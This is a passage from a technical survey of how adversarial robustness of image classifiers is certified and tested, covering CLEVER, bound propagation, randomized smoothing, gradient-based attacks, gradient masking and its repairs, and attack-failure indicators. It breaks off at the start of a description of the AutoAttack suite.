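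Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the average ℓ2 score for randomly chosen target classes was 0.30, and the attack's average distance was 0.65. The score should be the smaller of the two, because it estimates a lower bound on the distance needed and the attack gives an upper bound.

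The results for single images are less reassuring. On Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, the score was larger than the attack's distance for 23% of the images with random targets, so each of these images had an adversarial example within the estimated safe distance. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. On the two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. But on a small CIFAR-10 network, even the average score was larger than the attack's average distance. With the second most likely class as the target, the averages were 0.60 for the score and 0.26 for the attack.

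### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If sampling misses a steep region, the slope estimate â is too small and the score is too large, so the network appears more robust than it is.

His counterexample places a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network. The staircase rounds each colour value up to one of 255 levels per unit, which barely changes the picture and leaves the network as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER would therefore give the network the highest possible score, as if it were a constant function. This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless while its adversarial examples remain.

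Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep, narrow ramps to answer the possible objection that CLEVER does not apply to a function with jumps, which has no Lipschitz constant. The new function meets CLEVER's conditions, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. He added that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect by accident, giving the user a high score and no warning, for example when a unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero.

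In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues gave three answers to the concern that gradient masking can distort CLEVER's estimates. CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. It also samples many points around the image, so it will probably escape a small region of masked gradients. Finally, because the evaluator knows how the network works, they can run a staircase function normally in the forward pass and treat it as if it returned its input unchanged in the backward pass. This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, came from earlier work on attacks.

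Weng and colleagues then tested two input transformations of this kind on an ImageNet network with 121 layers. Neither inflated the score. With random targets, it averaged 0.36 for the plain network, 0.26 when they cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and 0.28 with JPEG compression.

The experiment resolves the objection for masking that the evaluator has recognised. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows about the staircase and removes it may get a reasonable estimate. His point about unnoticed masking still stands, as do the failures on Inception-v3, a network with no defence. Weng and colleagues also proposed a second version of the score, which uses the largest curvature in the ball as well as the gradient at the image. Like the first version, it estimates an unknown maximum from samples.

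CLEVER can still be useful alongside an attack. Weng and colleagues suggest that if its score is far below the distance the attack found, a stronger attack may exist. But the score cannot replace a proven lower bound.

### Bound propagation

A proof of robustness has to cover every input in the allowed set, including those that sampling would miss. Bound propagation does this by computing limits at each layer that are guaranteed to contain every value the layer can produce for those inputs. If the lower limit on the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score is above zero for every wrong class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

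The simplest version keeps a separate interval for each unit. Suppose an input x can range from 2 to 4, the network has two units, u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 1), and the margin is u − v. Then u lies between 2 and 4, and v between 1 and 3. Based on these intervals alone, the margin could be anything from 2 − 3 = −1 to 4 − 1 = 3, so they don't prove that it is positive. The margin is actually 1 for every allowed x, but separate intervals don't capture the fact that u and v rise together.

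CROWN, a more precise method, bounds each unit by linear functions of the input. Here it keeps u = x and v = x − 1, so it finds that u − v is exactly 1, which completes the proof.

Linear functions match a ReLU exactly only while its input stays on one side of zero. If the input z can range from −1 to 3, the output is never above the line 0.75 × (z + 1) and never below any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The space between the upper and lower lines includes values that the unit never produces, and this slack builds up from layer to layer. An improved version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the final bound as tight as possible, but it can still fail to certify an image that is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call such methods conservative, meaning that they either certify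 an image or decline to.

When bound propagation can't settle whether a network is robust, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. It picks a ReLU whose input z could be positive or negative and considers z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines this search with fast bound propagation on graphics processors.

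SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, shows how much the splitting contributes. It runs a gradient attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 120 properties of malware classifiers, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. But on a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, it proved 161, while α,β-CROWN proved 418.

### How far verification scales

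Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. It grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%) by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Many of these problems involve very small networks. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of larger or more complicated image classifiers.

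| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The largest network had the best result and the smallest networks had the worst, so parameter count alone does not determine how hard a proof is. The set of allowed changes also matters. Some VGG-16 problems allow changes to a single pixel, while the transformer problems allow changes to the whole image. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

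None of these percentages is a robust accuracy. The organisers of the other three benchmarks left out images that plain bound propagation could already verify, because they wanted difficult problems.

In the competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may reflect a real advance, but that cannot be confirmed from this benchmark. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a false claim of proof was unlikely to be caught. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

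Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this weakness with problems whose counterexamples are hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple's gradient attack found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 problems, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45. The problems are artificial, but the results show that a complete verifier can also find errors that an ordinary attack misses. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake of the main track on this benchmark. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no mistakes in the track, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

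### Randomized smoothing

Verification analyses a network as it is. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that is easier to reason about. Lecuyer and colleagues first used it to give provable guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee that its basic form allows. Starting from any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the image many times, lets f classify each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes:

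g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is highest

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each colour value. An attacker's change shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, but the old and new distributions still overlap heavily, so the votes can change only gradually. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 on a 224-by-224 colour image, its ℓ2 norm is about 194, while the certified changes have a norm of around 1.

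If f returns the winning class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g keeps its answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Since all the other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p_A, an evaluator can set p_B to that value. The formula then becomes

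R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the lower bound on the winning class's probability. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. If the evaluator can also show that no other class has a probability above 5%, the longer formula gives a radius of 0.73.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the evidence. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image "cat", and an attacker moves the image by δ. Among all classifiers with this vote share, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of "cat" votes after the move is

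Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ ÷ σ)

With σ = 0.5, this share falls from 90% to 75% at a distance of 0.3, to 61% at 0.5 and to 50% at 0.64, where "cat" can lose its majority. Every other classifier with the same starting share does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger ball from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case classifier fails just beyond R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. The evaluator first uses a small batch of noisy copies to identify the likely winner, then counts its votes on fresh copies and calculates a lower confidence bound for p, the lowest value compatible with the count at, say, 99.9% confidence. At that confidence level, a lower bound of 0.9 requires about 930 votes out of 1,000, or about 90,300 out of 100,000. If the bound is one half or lower, the evaluator certifies nothing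 for that image.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 1,000 copies vote for the same class, the lower bound p on that class's probability satisfies p^1000 = 0.001, which gives p = 0.993 and, with σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.23. A hundred times as many unanimous votes raise the radius only to 1.91. The guarantee is also statistical. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an evaluator who certifies 1,000 images should expect up to one false certificate.

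The method places no conditions on f, so it works with networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues used it on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could handle in 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate covers the whole budget.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
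|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. More noise extends the certificates to larger budgets but also hides more of the picture, which lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ separately for each budget, so the rows do not form the robustness curve of one classifier. Anyone deploying the system must pick one σ in advance. The guarantee applies to the whole voting procedure, so f on its own remains as vulnerable as it was.

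### Certified accuracy next to accuracy under attack

Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for certified accuracy on the six classifiers trained to make proofs possible. α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, checked 10,000 test images for each. If a complete verifier finishes on an image, it either proves the classifier robust there or shows that it is not. True robust accuracy on these images can therefore exceed certified accuracy by at most the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. The last column adds this share to certified accuracy to give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

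| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Out of time | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
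| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 8/255, the two bounds are so close that they practically determine the robust accuracy of both networks. The gap can be much wider for other networks. For Liao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the proved robust accuracy is 42%, while the accuracy under attack is 62%.

Some of the undecided images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and others may be robust but too hard to verify in the time allowed. The gap does not separate these two groups, so it does not measure how much the attacks overestimate robustness or how much the proofs underestimate it.

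More computing time can narrow the gap between certified and attack-tested accuracy, but it helps less for a smoothed classifier. Sampling more copies brings the estimate of p closer to its true value, and the certified radius stops growing once that estimate is accurate. The radius must be valid for every classifier with the same vote share, and the actual classifier may withstand much larger perturbations. Part of the gap can therefore remain no matter how many copies the evaluator samples.

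A gap between two different networks is even harder to interpret, because the networks differ as well as the methods. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Dong and colleagues attacked in 2020 kept 48.3% accuracy at 8/255, nearly 13 points more than the best certified accuracy in the table. The verifier's time limit can explain at most 1.3 of those points, because the certified network's true robust accuracy is no higher than 36.8%. Either the adversarially trained network is more robust, or the attack missed errors on more than a tenth of the images. Adversarial training gives a higher figure than certified training, but without a guarantee that a better attack won't reduce it.

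### Why certificates are hard to rank

Two networks can be ranked with confidence if the lower bound on one's robust accuracy is above the upper bound on the other's. The standard network in the table has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255, and attacks had already reduced the accuracy of Liao and colleagues' network to 62% at the same budget. Apart from sampling error, the first network is more robust at that budget, and no future attack can reverse the order.

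More often the ranges overlap. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but its true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's between 60.3% and 74.6%. If more than about three quarters of each network's undecided images are robust, the wide network is more robust overall. Certified accuracy depends partly on how easy a network is to verify, and also on the verifier and its time limit, so a difference between papers' results may be due to a faster computer.

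Certificates in different norms describe different attackers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) explains that symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only ℓ2 balls, and that researchers have developed other smoothing methods for regions of other shapes. Laplace noise, for example, gives guarantees in ℓ1.

A certificate for one norm can be converted to another, but the conversion loses much of the guarantee. If an attacker moves all 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet photograph by the same amount t, the ℓ2 size of the change is 388 × t. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees safety in ℓ∞ only up to about 0.4/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the same radius covers about 2.9/255. A smoothed classifier may withstand larger ℓ∞ changes than its ℓ2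 certificate guarantees.

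## How attacks search for errors, and how the search can fail

Most attacks search for a harmful change to the input by following the gradient of the loss. Many defences have received high scores by disrupting this search without removing the errors.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph, moves every colour value by the whole budget in a single step:

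x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

The attack requires one forward and one backward pass. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the worst allowed change exactly. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so the best direction at the original image may be wrong at the edge of the budget. FGSM can still be effective, and a deeper digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of FGSM's adversarial examples at the same budget. But Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM's inventors designed it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to test defences, and they advise against using it as the only attack.

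### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every small step. It needs the network, an image x with its label y, a loss function, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
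4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid colour range goes back to the end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, or stop as soon as the network makes an error.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Suppose a colour value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The random start moves it to 125. The gradient is positive, so the value moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. Because other pixels have also changed, the gradient for this one may now be negative, in which case the next step moves it back to 126. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make this kind of correction. For an ℓ2 budget, attackers usually step along the gradient itself and project by shrinking the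 whole change to length ε.

The step size α and the number of steps must be chosen together. With α = 2 and a limit of ε = 8, a pixel value needs four steps to reach the limit, so three steps would leave part of the allowed change unused. If α is too large, the image jumps from one side of the allowed region to the other and can miss errors in between.

Random restarts help because one run may get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, although a higher loss exists elsewhere. The evaluator runs the attack from several random points and combines the runs image by image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested an adversarially trained digit classifier with a budget of 0.3 and more and more computation:

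| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

With the network and budget unchanged, the error rate under attack rises from 4.4% in the top row to 10.7% in the bottom row. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a similarly trained network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

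Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher losses could exist. Their evidence comes from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and does not cover the many defences that change the shape of the loss.

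The loss function determines the direction in which the attack searches. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the same loss as in training. A common alternative is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network makes an error. An attacker can also target each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues note that these targeted runs sometimes find errors that a single untargeted run misses, although in theory the untargeted run should be enough.

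### Searching without gradients

Score-based black-box attacks estimate the gradient from the network's probabilities or logits. SPSA, the attack that Uesato and colleagues used to break several defences, draws a random direction v in which every entry is +1 or −1, then measures the loss a small distance h away on either side of the image:

gradient estimate = v × (L(x + hv, y) − L(x − hv, y)) ÷ 2h

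One such estimate is very noisy, so SPSA averages many, takes a step, and projects the result back into the perturbation budget, as PGD does. With 16 random directions, each step requires 32 queries.

Decision-based attacks use only the network's predicted class. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image along the border between right and wrong answers, rejecting any move that restores the correct answer. According to Carlini and colleagues, it often finds changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. More than 100,000 queries is not unusual for a black-box attack.

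These attacks are slow, but they can succeed where a network's gradients are useless. They are weaker against defences that use randomness, because two measurements of the loss then differ partly by chance and partly because of the change to the input.

### How a defence makes gradients useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls gradient masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients" and identifies three causes.

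**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because part of the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding has the same effect on gradients as the staircase in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. One defence enlarges each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position. Each gradient then applies to only one combination of size and position, and the next image the classifier receives will probably have a different one.

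**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur in very long computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model to "purify" an image pixel by pixel before classifying it, and the gradient has to pass back through every stage. If the gradient shrinks by 10% at each of 100 stages, about 0.003% remains.

Masking can also arise unintentionally during training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that a network trained on one-step attacks can achieve a low training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its gradients so that the one-step attack produces harmless images. In experiments, one-step attacks on such networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that training on FGSM examples reduced their digit classifier's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that result alone doesn't show whether the classifier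 became more robust or the attack became weaker.

### Two standard repairs

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Weng and colleagues later applied to CLEVER, deals with shattered gradients. In the backward pass, any smooth function close to the troublesome part can take its place. JPEG compression returns nearly the same image, so the simplest approximation treats it as if it did nothing. If g is the compression and f the classifier, then

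∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version and uses it to change the uncompressed one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on the forward pass too, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

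Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Before each step, the attacker draws k samples r₁, …, r_k of the defence's random choices and averages the gradients:

average gradient = (1/k) × the sum over all i of ∇L(x, y; rᵢ)

The average points towards a change that works for most random choices, including ones the attacker has not sampled. The attacker needs only a modest sample at each step, even though the resizing defence has 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many of them as computationally impossible. Against another defence, which randomly switches off units inside the network, ten samples per step were enough.

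A third option, for some vanishing gradients, is reparameterization. The attacker searches over another variable z and builds the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the purifying step leaves x unchanged. The gradient then does not have to pass through that step.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues used these repairs to attack defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof, and kept to each paper's own threat model. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

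| Defence | Data | Source of masking | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
| Random switching-off of units | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 9% |
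| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 15% |

In the original evaluation of random resizing and padding, the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network classified correctly without an attack. EOT reduced this to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the altered image fooled the classifier in all ten random draws. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 46% to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

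Thermometer encoding shows how masking can hide a loss of robustness. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the designers had trained the network against their own weak attack. PixelDefend combined with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

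The two defences without masking both use adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not significantly reduce the accuracy reported for either. The cascade version scored low, but this is consistent with its designers' claims, since they had reported 16% after a strong attack of their own. One of the seven failures, the local intrinsic dimensionality method, should count for less because its inventors had offered it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defence.

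### Too few steps

A search can also fail when the gradients are usable but the attack stops too soon. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version, and its inventors tested it with 20 steps of PGD. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that 100 steps reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.1% at a budget of 16/255, about the same as for an ordinary network. The defence had made the attack slower, which Athalye and colleagues argue is not robustness, because a real attacker can run the attack for longer.

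Evaluators can check for this by plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) tested a network trained to keep its logits small, and *MemLoss* (2025) tested one trained on recycled adversarial examples.

| PGD steps | Logit squeezing | MemLoss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% | – |
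| 40 | 45.33% | 52.23% |
| 100 | 42.36% | – |
| 200 | – | 52.13% |
| 400 | 41.58% | – |
| 500 | – | 52.10% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% | 52.10% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. The second network passes this check easily. The first network's accuracy falls by 4.4 points between 20 and 40 steps and is still falling at 1,000, although *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* describes the effect of more steps as small.

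A flat curve means only that this attack, with these settings, has stopped improving. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that logit squeezing and a related method distort the loss surface without making networks robust. Default PGD missed many of the errors, and finding them required a systematic search over the attack's settings and many random restarts.

### An unsuitable loss

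Defensive distillation trains a network to be extremely confident. Once the correct logit is ahead by about 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can follow a very small gradient but not a zero one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) retested such a network with a loss that uses the logits directly, and accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

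Switching to a loss based on logits can weaken an attack. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss based on differences between logits. Against distillation, the logit loss reduced accuracy to 0%, while cross-entropy left it at 99%. But against a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the logit loss left accuracy at 68%, compared with 3% for cross-entropy. An evaluator who tried only one loss would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the two defences.

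### Warning signs

A failed search often produces results that a successful one could not. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterated one.** Both have the same budget, and the iterated attack searches more of it, so it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.**
- **An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.**
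- **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not increase success.** DEEPSEC's results on handwritten digits had this fault.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its original evaluation. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

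The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues turns these signs into routine tests and adds others. Evaluators should compare attacks image by image, since a white-box attack can be stronger on average and still miss errors that a black-box attack finds. They should use at least ten random starting points. If a defence relies on randomness, they should fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then succeeds, because an attack that fails even without randomness is probably faulty. They should also remove the parts meant to provide security and attack the remaining network. If it still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack. Before relying on a new attack, they should show that it works on a network already known to be vulnerable.

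Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why passing such tests proves little, using parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be. The defence showed none of the five signs in its original evaluation. Popovic and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers adversarially with and without the noise. For one pair at a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network's accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the defence. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks they tested. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this averaging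 (EOT) to the checklist but acknowledge that the checklist would still miss some cases.

Recent papers still use these tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and reports masking in one type of model. On the other types, PGD finds more errors than SPSA, which the paper treats as confirmation that they have no masking. This conclusion is too strong because both attacks may miss the same errors.

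The setup of a test also affects what it can detect. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum-inspired models, requires four tests before any claim of robustness. All 50 combinations of model and random seed passed, but the study checked each combination on a single image. One test requires that the loss never falls as the budget grows. This test can hardly fail, because the evaluation carries successful changes over from smaller budgets to larger ones. In separate PGD runs without the carry-over, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 cases.

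### Indicators of attack failure

The five signs suggest that something is wrong but do not identify the cause. Pintor and colleagues link each of six possible failures to a measurement that software can make on each image, and to a repair.

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | EOT |
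| Success thrown away | The network made an error during the attack, but not on the final image | Return the best image found |
| Stopped too early | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Part of the defence ignored | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
| Stuck in a flat region | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | A different loss |

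The evaluator checks the gradients on a few images before running the full attack, because unusable gradients would make a full run useless. The evaluator takes the other measurements afterwards. Software can apply the first four repairs almost automatically, but the last two require someone who understands the defence.

The third failure is a bug in the attack's code. In 2021, the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the image from the last step, even when an earlier image had fooled the network. In the original test of the k-Winners-Take-All defence, the attack found and then discarded an error on 23% of the images.

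That evaluation also had noisy gradients and too few steps. After fixing all three problems, Pintor and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators were still active, so the true figure may be lower. For another defence, a group of networks trained to make different mistakes, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 alone was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to 0%.

These results come from 100 images per network, which gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, but the drops are much larger. Pintor and colleagues mostly picked defences that others had already broken, so the experiments show that the indicators detect known failures. There is less evidence on false alarms, but no indicator was active in two evaluations that they considered sound, one of an undefended network and the other of an adversarially trained one.

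Pintor and colleagues then tested six more recent robust models at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Even with no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on two to five of the ten images checked for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that the reported accuracies are unreliable. The failures show that the search can get stuck on these models, but not that it missed errors within 8/255 or how far a better attack would lower the accuracy.

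### Watching the attack step by step

Another way to look for problems is to record what happens during the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) followed 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three small networks that sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

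| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule recorded the loss at every step, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the network first made an error. The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same average loss curves, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440. Since their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points and one would expect similar curves. This comparison therefore does not settle whether loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

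The similarity between gradients at successive steps is 1 when the gradient keeps its direction and 0 when the new direction is unrelated to the old one. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one trained at 0.2. Because the more robust network had the less steady gradients, the steadiness of a network's gradients does not prove either masking or robustness.

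Durgule found that the step at which the first error occurred separated the three networks most clearly. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This measure partly repeats robust accuracy, because the images that survive the last step are the ones the network still classifies correctly. The timing of the other failures also helps show whether the attack ran long enough, since many failures in the last few steps suggest that a longer attack would cause more. The step of the first error also depends on the step size, so networks can be compared only when the attack settings are the same.

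## Standard attack suites and public leaderboards

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks used to test it, along with the step size, loss and number of steps, so results from different papers were hard to compare. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues warned of common mistakes, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow it could overestimate robustness. To avoid adjusting the test for each new defence, they built AutoAttack, a suite that runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network. It has become the usual test for robust image classifiers.

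### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with large steps that explore the whole allowed region and shortens them when progress stalls:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the allowed range in one move.
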